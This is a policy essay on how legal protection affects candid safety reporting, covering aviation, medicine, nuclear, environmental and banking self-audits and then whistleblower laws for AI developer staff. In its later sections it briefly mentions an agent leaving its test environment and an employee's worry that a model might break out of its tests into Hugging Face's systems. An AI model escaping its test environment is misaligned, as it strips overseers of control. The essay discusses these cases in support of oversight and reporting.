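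Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two promises the FAA makes to people who report incidents. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the person who filed it. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence even if it learns of the mistake in another way, such as from a controller, though it may still record that she broke a rule. To qualify, she must prove that she filed on time, the violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found another violation by her in the previous five years. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, more recently gives much the same terms. Reynard, who directed the reporting system, thought it might have worked without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

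This design separates the reward for reporting from the content of the report. The FAA needs to know only that the pilot filed, and it never sees her name attached to her report, so she gains nothing from the FAA by making herself look careful. An AI developer's employee who answers a staff survey has less protection, because she may be rewarded or punished for the answer itself.

Reynard writes that people admitted human errors in more than 70 percent of the reports to NASA. But NASA's analysts may not check a reporter's account with anyone else, so some of those admissions may be incomplete or self-serving.

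### Two attempts to withdraw immunity

The FAA had offered immunity before. From January 1968, it promised not to discipline anyone involved in a near midair collision if someone reported it. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explains that many people seemed to keep quiet for fear of enforcement, and that those who did report often left out useful information. The agency planned to run the study for one year but kept renewing the offer.

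The FAA ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). The agency's official reason, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), was that later data had confirmed the first year's findings and it no longer needed the policy. It still asked pilots to report, and said it would respond with corrections rather than discipline.

Eisenbraun writes that report volume "fell dramatically" after the FAA revoked the immunity. That would be a good test of whether protection matters, but he gives no counts from before or after. He also dates the revocation to about a year into the study, although the FAA's circular shows that the immunity lasted four years. If reports fell after the first year, the cause must have been something else, because people were still protected. Many in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the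 data they supplied, which could have discouraged them from reporting. If reports fell in 1972, when the immunity ended, its loss is a better explanation, although the FAA also cancelled its postage-free reporting form on the same day.

The second attempt came in 1979, when Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to end the NASA system's relief from penalties while keeping reports confidential. He told Congress that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

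John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 percent of the halted cases had failed because the agency did not or could not ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. The two sides compromised, and from July 1979 a report protected only the person who filed it instead of everyone involved in the incident. Reynard believed that the FAA would otherwise have eventually abolished the more generous terms, and the program with them.

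People kept reporting under the narrower terms. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of 32,000 a year two decades later. But the compromise also gave people a reason to file more reports. If a captain, a first officer and a controller were all involved in one mistake, a single report had once protected all three, and now each had to file their own. Eisenbraun predicted that the number of reports might not fall, for this reason, while their character changed.

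### Why counts are weak evidence of candor

Suppose pilots notice 500 of the 1,000 near misses in a year and report 40 percent of those, or 200. If better training helps them notice 750 of the 1,000 and they still report 40 percent, the number of reports rises to 300. An official who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that pilots had become more willing to report or that flying had become more dangerous.

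After air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and the government fired most of them, the FAA mistakenly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group used the freedom of information law to get the original field reports and found that many of the pilots' reports had never reached the agency's database. The FAA later raised its count of reports from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

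The counts also depend on pilots' judgment. The FAA accepted a report as a near miss if the pilot believed it was one, whatever the distance between the aircraft, so a frightening news story could raise the total even if traffic stayed the same. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985 and 138 in 2005, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012). Airlines had to install collision-avoidance equipment between those years, so much of the fall is probably real, but no one could tell that from the totals alone. When reports fell in 1988, the FAA could not determine how much of the decrease was due to its own safety measures, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

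An independent record of incidents is more useful than self-reports. Bellamy (2013) reported that the number of recorded incidents in which aircraft flew too close together doubled to 4,394 in 2012, after the FAA began recording every one automatically instead of relying on pilots and controllers to report them. The new system also caught breaches that nobody on board or on the ground had noticed, so the increase doesn't show that people had been hiding half of the incidents.

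### Airline programs and the courts

American Airlines started a different kind of program in 1994. By March 2025, 262 U.S. operators were running 767 such programs. An employee reports to a group that includes the airline, the union and the FAA, and in return gets limited protection from discipline. The airline can fix a local problem quickly because it knows where the problem happened.

However, both the employer and the regulator take part in these programs. NASA, which has an interest in defending its own model, warns that fear of liability can distort what people report to them, and that a company may suppress findings that make it look bad. Unless the company shares its reports, other airlines also learn nothing from them, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Most of the programs now support sharing their reports with NASA.

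Legal protection for pilots' safety reports has gaps. In 2012 Congress exempted the reports from freedom of information requests to the FAA, but a court can still order an airline to hand them over. A federal judge in Florida protected American Airlines' reports in 1997, in lawsuits over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to protect the reports of Comair, a regional airline, after a crash in Lexington. Airlines kept running the reporting programs. Pilots may care more about keeping their licences than about what a plaintiff's lawyer might read, or they may never have heard of the Kentucky ruling.

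### Peer review and the 2005 Act

Lawsuits are a bigger worry in medicine. When a patient is harmed, a committee of doctors often reviews a colleague's work, and nearly every American state has a law that keeps at least some of the committee's discussions from plaintiffs. A federal judge in Washington gave the usual justification in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* in 1970, which is that doctors would not criticise one another candidly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. Federal courts often decline to apply this protection to claims under federal law, so doctors who join a review cannot be sure it will stay private.

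Congress added national protection for medical error reports in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that collects them and gives advice. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The Act also forbids the hospital to punish an employee for reporting in good faith. It does not protect patients' charts or other original records, even if the hospital sends copies to the organisation.

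The best evidence on how much hospital staff report comes from the inspector general of the US health department. Reviewers searched the medical records of Medicare patients for harm during hospital stays in October 2008, then checked which of these events staff had entered in the hospitals' own reporting systems. The inspector general concluded in 2012 that staff had not reported 86 percent of them. The first patient safety organisations were only just starting in 2008, so the study did not test the effect of the Patient Safety Act.

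Hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 62 percent of all the harmful events reportable. A nurse may see a known side effect of a drug as bad luck rather than an incident, and legal protection would not change that. But the administrators were explaining why other people had not reported, and a nurse who was afraid to report an error had good reason to tell them she hadn't thought it needed reporting.

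Since 2004, Danish health staff have had to report adverse events, and the authorities may not use a report to discipline or prosecute the person who made it. Staff filed several thousand reports in the first year, and a decade later the annual total had passed 100,000. By then Denmark had extended the system from hospitals to family doctors, pharmacies and nursing homes, and had invited patients and relatives to report too, so the rise is poor evidence that hospital staff became franker. Danish patients can also claim compensation for many injuries without proving negligence in court, so they lose less when reports stay confidential.

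### Florida opens the records

In November 2004, about 81 percent of Florida's voters approved Amendment 7, a constitutional amendment that gives patients a right to see health care providers' records of adverse medical incidents, including the peer review files that state law had kept secret. Trial lawyers had backed the measure, and hospitals and doctors warned that it would make frank review impossible. State legislators tried to narrow it the next year, but in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court struck down most of the limits and held that patients could see records from before the vote.

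The outcome data are too thin to show whether removing protection through the Florida amendment silenced staff. Hospitals there must report the most serious incidents to the state regardless of the amendment, so the number of those reports could hold steady even if doctors wrote less in committee minutes. Doctors complained that review had become guarded, but this is weak evidence because many of them had opposed the amendment from the start.

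The lawsuits show that hospitals looked for another protected channel after the amendment, rather than all ceasing to write reports. The 2005 Act offered one within a year of the vote, and hospitals began to argue that incident reports collected for a patient safety organisation were exempt from disclosure under the state constitution. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court rejected that argument in a case about records that state law required the hospital to create or keep. Hospitals in other states also joined patient safety organisations, so the amendment may explain only part of the move to them.

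A researcher could get a better answer by using the inspector general's method. Reviewers would look for harmful events in medical charts from Florida and a neighbouring state, for years before and after 2004, and check what share of those events staff had reported. If the share fell in Florida but not in the other state, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect. The reviewers would also need to read the reports, because a doctor can file one with almost no detail.

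### What patients lose

Suppose a patient dies overnight when nobody responds to a heart monitor. The hospital's confidential analysis finds that nurses on the ward had been silencing the alarm for weeks because it kept going off for no reason. The family cannot obtain that analysis, but they can obtain the chart, ask for the alarm's electronic log, and have a lawyer question the nurses under oath.

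Defenders of privilege reply that the family is no worse off than if the hospital had never investigated, since the original facts are still available and the hospital might not have written the analysis without protection. This argument is strong when the facts survive outside the analysis and the family knows where to look. It is weaker if the chart records only that the patient died at 3 a.m. The family may never think to ask for the log, and by the time a lawyer questions the nurses, they may have forgotten how often they silenced the alarm. Later patients choosing a hospital are also worse off, because they will never learn that there was anything to ask about.

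Reports benefit the public only if someone uses them. In the early years of the NASA system, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them over high ground at 3,500 feet. One had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In the system's first quarter, NASA sent out 130 such alerts and received replies to 108. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they never saw a result, so each reporter gets a newsletter with the returned strip.

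According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the system has since received more than 1.4 million reports and issued over 6,000 alerts without ever revealing a reporter's identity. That is about one alert for every 230 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. Many of the other reports describe problems NASA already knows about, but they may still be useful because researchers search the database for patterns.

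But a hazard can go unaddressed for years even when pilots report it candidly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that voluntary reports and FAA data had pointed to repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since 2011. The FAA had not acted on this information.

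### Where AI developers differ

An engineer at an AI developer would have trouble getting the same anonymity as a pilot. Thousands of American pilots fly the same type of airliner, so deleting the airline's name and the flight number hides a reporter well. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and few of their staff see any particular failure, so the details alone could identify an engineer. NASA also needs many reports to find trends, and a few hundred people with close knowledge of unreleased models would not file many. The nuclear industry, which also has few operators, relies more on confidential reviews of whole plants.

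The FAA could reassure pilots by promising not to suspend their licences, because it was the body they feared. An engineer at an AI developer is more likely to fear her manager, the loss of her shares or a reputation for disloyalty among future employers. No government agency can remove those risks in exchange for a report, although a law could forbid some kinds of retaliation.

An even more important difference is what gets reported. A pilot describes an event with a date, an altitude and often a radar trace. The aviation model could cover some AI reports with little change, such as one about an agent that left its test environment or a monitoring step that a team skipped to meet a deadline. But an engineer who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a model could soon do a junior researcher's job has no incident to report, no violation to be excused for, and no obvious date from which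 to count a ten-day filing deadline.

The medical compromise, which protects analysis but leaves facts open, also works badly for such a judgment. A hospital that keeps its analysis private still has to produce the patient's chart. The engineer's view rests on weeks of use that she cannot fully document. If the law protected her analysis and left only the facts open, a plaintiff or regulator would get many test logs but very little of what she knew. Excluding accidents from protection, as NASA does, would not change this much, because her judgment is most useful before anything has gone wrong.

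## Confidential self-audits in the environmental, nuclear and banking industries

A company that audits itself judges its own conduct, as an AI developer does in a risk report, whereas a pilot reports a single event. Some American states let companies keep environmental audits out of court. Nuclear plants receive confidential grades from their own industry, and banks are not allowed to reveal what their examiners think of them. Supporters of each arrangement say that secrecy makes people franker. But secrecy could make staff franker with their company without making the company franker with its regulator.

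### Environmental audits

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own air pollution and told Colorado's regulators about the violations it found. Companies that did this faced large fines for problems that regulators might never have detected, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe, and they called for protection. By 2001 half the states had adopted some kind of audit or self-policing policy, according to Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*

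The states offered two main protections, privilege and immunity. Privilege keeps an audit report out of administrative and civil proceedings, and sometimes criminal ones. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) reports that companies usually lose this privilege if they do not diligently correct the violation, and that it does not cover records the law already requires. Immunity cancels or reduces the penalty for a violation that the company discloses. Environmental groups called such laws a free pass for polluters. Supporters replied that without them companies would not look for violations, because prosecutors could use the audits to find them.

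The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to make audits privileged. Under a 1995 policy, it instead waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it, provided that the violation caused no serious harm. The deadline for disclosure was originally 10 days and is now 21. The company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so it cannot profit from the violation.

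Suppose a company has found a violation that would cost $5,000 to disclose and clean up, or $100,000 if inspectors found it. If the chance of an inspection is 2 percent, silence costs $2,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money says nothing. At 15 percent, silence costs $15,000, and the company discloses the violation. Immunity can also make disclosure cheaper than silence by reducing the $5,000. Privilege doesn't change these figures, but it may make a company less afraid that disclosing the violation will lead someone to demand the rest of its audit.

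*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) tested these predictions on about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Only 325 disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001. For a typical facility, the chance of disclosing was about 2 in 10,000. A state immunity law raised that chance by about 2 in 10,000, as did at least one inspection in the previous five years. Privilege had no detectable effect.

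Inspections mattered more consistently than immunity. When Stafford looked only at the roughly 35,000 largest waste producers, the effect of immunity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but facilities that inspectors had not visited were still clearly less likely to disclose. However, inspectors may visit the facilities with the most violations, which would also have the most to disclose, and Stafford did not model how many violations each facility had. Nearly every state with immunity also had privilege, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

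Short and Toffel (2005), in *Turning Themselves In*, reached similar conclusions. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. They found some evidence that immunity made disclosure more likely, but none that privilege did. But Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, compared 551 companies that had used the EPA's policy with others that had not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to use it. This difference may be partly because he studied companies rather than individual facilities, and a head office could decide to disclose for reasons unrelated to any one plant's inspectors.

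The disclosed violations were also mostly minor. More than 90 percent of those that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have disclosed these because the policy forgives most of the fine when a violation saved them little money. They may also have wanted to distract regulators from serious violations, since disclosing a minor one could make an inspection less likely. Stafford estimated that disclosing a violation cut a facility's chance of inspection the next year by about four-fifths on average, and from 15 percent to about 0.1 percent for a typical facility with a poor record.

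Some companies that voluntarily reported their own violations became cleaner. In the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterward. But the evidence was strong only for facilities that already had clean records, so it gave regulators little reason to relax their scrutiny of habitual violators that reported themselves.

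### What privilege may have changed

Companies that keep an audit secret may still act on it. In a 2005 study, Stafford followed about 9,500 large producers and handlers of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. For a representative facility covered by the EPA's policy, the estimated chance of a violation was 18 percent. State audit privilege lowered it to 15 percent, although the estimated chance of inspection also fell, from 31 to 28 percent. Adding immunity to the privilege raised the estimated chance of a violation to 16 percent.

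Her measure treated a facility with one missing form the same as one with a dozen serious violations. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, looked at toxic pollution instead and found a similar pattern. Privilege tended to reduce pollution and inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. They argue that privilege encourages companies to audit themselves, while sweeping immunity gives them less reason to prevent violations.

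If they are right, privilege can lead a company to audit itself more frankly without telling its regulator any more, which would explain why privilege appears to reduce violations but not to increase disclosures. None of these researchers read the audits, though. They inferred frank auditing from cleaner facilities, and states that passed privilege laws may have differed from others in ways the studies did not capture.

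The threat of inspection seems to have prompted many of the environmental disclosures. An inspector can find an illegal discharge by taking a sample, but AI developers have no equivalent. If regulators cannot check whether a model is dangerous, the threat of inspection gives the developer less reason to disclose its staff's doubts. A regulator could still check whether the company had asked its staff, kept their answers and passed on a fair summary.

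### Grades for nuclear plants

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who know the work well enough to recognise a shortcut. The team watches operators and maintenance crews, interviews staff and compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the grade. It does not publish the grade or the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can read the reports but does not publish them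 either.

A bad grade still has consequences. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings where chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. An executive may care more about looking incompetent to sixty peers than about a newspaper story, and the peers are harder to mislead.

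INPO's reviewers could be very frank, but secrecy made it easier for managers to ignore them. They had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in March 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, whose chief executive then retired early.

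Frankness also did not guarantee that reviewers would find a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. Both INPO's confidential reviews and the NRC's inspections, whose results are public, had missed it. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had demanded the information, so compulsion had not produced candor either.

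American nuclear plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in 1980. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect.

An industry body for AI developers would lack some of the conditions that make INPO work. When the utilities founded it, most had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by showing a distant utility how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so a visiting engineer from a rival could learn things worth far more than the safety advice she gave.

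### *Critical Mass* and the fear of losing reports

INPO also gave reports on incidents at nuclear plants to the NRC, on condition that the agency not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts commercial information that is "confidential", and the parties argued for eight years over what that word meant.

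The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC in 1992. It reasoned that if an agency can force a company to hand over information, publishing that information may make it less reliable but will not stop the supply. If the company supplies the information voluntarily, publication may stop the supply altogether. The court therefore held that voluntarily supplied information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

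Critical Mass objected that the NRC could have ordered the utilities to provide the reports, and that agencies and companies could now hide information by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. The court answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that the new test left nobody independent to check whether a supplier's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

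Under this rule, a supplier need not prove that publication would stop anyone from sharing information. The court accepted that publishing voluntary reports generally carries this risk, and asked only how the supplier normally treats them. The risk was plausible for INPO, whose reports depended on plant staff describing their own mistakes. But the rule also protects a company that would have kept reporting even if its reports were published.

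In 2019 the Supreme Court made the distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports much less important. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked for government data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It rejected the older requirement that releasing a compulsory report be likely to cause substantial competitive harm. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to identify a foreseeable harm before they withhold a record, but courts have disagreed about what that means for business information. An AI developer that gave a federal agency an internal risk assessment could probably rely on the exemption for confidential business information if it kept the assessment private everywhere else.

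### Secret ratings for banks

American bank examiners grade each bank from 1 to 5 overall and on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal rules forbid the bank to publish the grades or the examination report. Although examiners can demand almost any record, they may need to promise secrecy to hear what managers think about a loan that is still being repaid but looks shaky.

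Regulators give three main reasons for secrecy. Depositors who learned of a bad grade might all withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered. Managers might stop volunteering problems. Examiners might soften their criticism if they knew it could start a run. In 1992 the court that decided *Critical Mass* cited the need for candor between banks and examiners, describing supervision as a continuing exchange of comments and responses. It confirmed that examiners' opinions are privileged in lawsuits, though facts are not, and judges can order the opinions disclosed for good cause.

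Confidentiality has not always led managers to report openly. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left key data about the office out of its regular reports to examiners. Because those reports were confidential, fear of public exposure cannot easily explain the omission, though the bank may have feared the examiners.

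Examiners also held back among colleagues, even though the public could not read their reports. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed so much. Staff told him that they were afraid to contradict their superiors, who could read the reports, and that the search for consensus watered down their findings.

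The sharpest criticism of secrecy followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve then published its confidential files, which showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and that examiners had criticised its risk management. Depositors and shareholders could not have known this. If they had, some might have moved their money or pressed for changes while the bank could still be fixed.

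But the bank had already disclosed its largest weakness in its accounts, some $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and most depositors paid no attention until it was too late. In its own review, the Federal Reserve also blamed supervisors for acting too slowly on what they knew. Nobody can say whether publishing a bad grade in 2022 would have saved the bank or started the run earlier.

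In 2001 Robert DeYoung and colleagues found that the secret grades examiners gave large banks contained information that did not show up in bond prices until months later. Regulators have also published some of their estimates without causing runs. In May 2009, during a banking crisis, the Federal Reserve announced how much 19 large banks might lose in a deeper recession, and investors were mostly reassured. But investors also knew that the government stood ready to supply capital, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would react to similar news about a small bank without that support.

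Opening the files only after a bank fails makes examiners who warned about it look wise and those who didn't look negligent, but outsiders never see the needless warnings about banks that survived. In the earlier model, this raises the penalty for silence and leaves the penalty for a false alarm unchanged, which could make examiners more candid or lead them to warn about everything.

### The candor argument in court

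Courts have had to decide whether a company can keep its self-criticism from people who sue it. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), the case that also shaped medical peer review, the estate of a dead patient asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his care. The judge refused, and other courts built on his ruling to recognise a privilege for "self-critical analysis". The argument for it has three premises:

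1. Frank self-criticism prevents future harm.
2. People will criticise themselves and their colleagues less frankly if opponents in a lawsuit can read what they say.
3. The public loses more from the missing criticism than plaintiffs lose from the missing evidence.

Some judges later applied the privilege to employers' reviews of their own hiring, and in 1994 a federal judge in Florida applied it to a company's analysis of its past pollution. The Supreme Court has never adopted the privilege, and federal appeals courts have mostly declined to.

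The appeals court in San Francisco challenged the second premise in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). A seaman injured aboard a cruise ship wanted the minutes of its safety committee. The court assumed that the privilege might exist but held that it could not cover routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. It thought discovery would rarely stop companies from conducting such reviews, because they already have strong reasons to do so, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. It added that companies do not normally expect routine reviews to stay confidential.

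This argument is persuasive when a problem is cheap to fix. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, a company that cares only about money may prefer not to have a written warning if acting on it would be expensive. The court also considered whether the meeting would take place, rather than what people would say there. A shipping line can hold a safety meeting every month and record loose handrails in the minutes while everyone avoids mentioning that the crew is too small. Similarly, a law can require an AI developer to produce a risk report but cannot make an engineer include her strongest doubt.

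The Supreme Court considered the confidentiality of individual reviewers' judgments in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). After the university denied her tenure, professor Rosalie Tung complained of race and sex discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) demanded the confidential reviews of her work and that of male colleagues. The university said that academics would stop writing candid reviews if the agency could read them. The justices unanimously ordered the university to hand over the reviews.

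The justices thought the university's prediction that reviewers would hold back was speculative. They suggested that some reviewers might become less candid, while others would support their opinions with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. They also noted that Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities without creating a privilege for such reviews, so the Court should not add one.

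The justices cited no experiments. The *BMJ* trials later gave their view some support, but the 1984 study of recommendation letters is evidence against it, and a tenure review is at least as similar to a recommendation letter as it is to a review of a medical paper. The Court's confidence in professors also does not easily apply to an engineer who criticises her own employer's model, because she could lose her job, while an outside academic who reviews a stranger has little at stake.

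The third premise depends on who seeks the evidence. In a private lawsuit, a judge weighs one injured person's need for evidence against the safety of future patients or passengers. A government agency also represents those future people, and courts have usually refused to apply the privilege against it. A developer therefore could not count on the privilege to keep its staff's doubts from a regulator, though it would have a somewhat better chance against a private plaintiff.

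## Protections available to AI developer staff

An employer may dismiss an engineer for writing down a doubt about a model, and someone who later sues the employer may use what she wrote as evidence. The laws that protect AI staff deal almost entirely with dismissal and other retaliation. Courts have mostly refused to let companies keep their self-criticism out of lawsuits, so developers and researchers have looked for other ways to make frank answers safer, such as testing run by lawyers and surveys that hide who gave each answer.

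### Retaliation under California's SB 53

The staff protections in California's SB 53 have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it exists. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

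The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the law, but credited it with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

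Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks a system card misleads the public about catastrophic risk can report it under this law, because SB 53 makes such statements illegal. She has no clear protection for reporting that a model is dangerous if the company has broken no rule.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The company's burden matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns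 about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 might not have protected her, since concerns about a product's effect on children would probably not meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally. The channel makes staff less likely to stay silent, but it may encourage them to hedge to protect themselves. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous may have to describe a failure vaguely, and the directors will learn less from her report.

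Reports that covered employees make to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but the attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. Before doing so, the state must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list of risks does not include the employee's confidentiality, although the attorney general must protect it in the anonymised summary of staff reports due each year from January 2027.

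### What an employee must believe

Other laws differ mainly in what a person has to believe before they protect her.

| Law | What she must reasonably believe | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | There is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company has violated the act | In force |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | The employer has broken the law, or its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
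| EU Whistleblower Directive | The company has breached EU law in a listed field, which now includes the AI Act | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The company has broken federal law on AI, left a security gap, or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Pending |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's older labour law is the main protection for staff, and it does not require a threat to 50 people. An engineer in New York could therefore safely report a danger that her colleague in San Francisco could not.

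Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which relies on outside audits. In 2026 California added SB 813, on independent bodies that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. Auditors may give staff someone outside the company to talk to. But staff will tell an auditor little that the company has not already heard if their manager sits in on the interview or the auditor tells the company who said what.

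Since November 2025, staff have been able to write directly to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted online tool, which also lets officials send follow-up questions to anonymous reporters. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. It also shields them from some lawsuits by their employer, for instance over trade secrets, if they had good reason to think the disclosure was necessary. But the directive only covers reports of suspected breaches, and an engineer employed in California would have trouble relying on European employment rights.

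British law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. A contract term is void insofar as it tries to prevent a protected report. This should limit Google's ability to enforce the lifetime ban on criticism that its British staff found in their contracts, though a social media post is much harder to protect than a report to a regulator.

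None of these laws fits the engineer who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a model could soon do a junior colleague's job. Her opinion describes neither a violation nor, by itself, a danger. She would also have to judge, for example, that automated research could get out of control and that the company has no plan for it, and she may be less sure of that.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* counts 22 groups in favour and repeats Grassley's argument that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements have a chilling effect on staff.

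The bill would fill a gap in federal law, which has no general whistleblower statute for private companies, only separate ones for particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its tests and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her if she had warned the government. They note that courts have not required a catastrophe before a danger counts as "substantial and specific", a phrase federal employees have relied on for decades. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

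The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the proposed federal protections would cover former employees and contractors and allow six years to bring a claim. They would not offer a reward for reporting.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A July vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50–46, and the Senate had still not taken it up by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January 2027 lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

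Congress could also weaken the protections staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By December, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The final wording would determine whether California's protections for staff survive.

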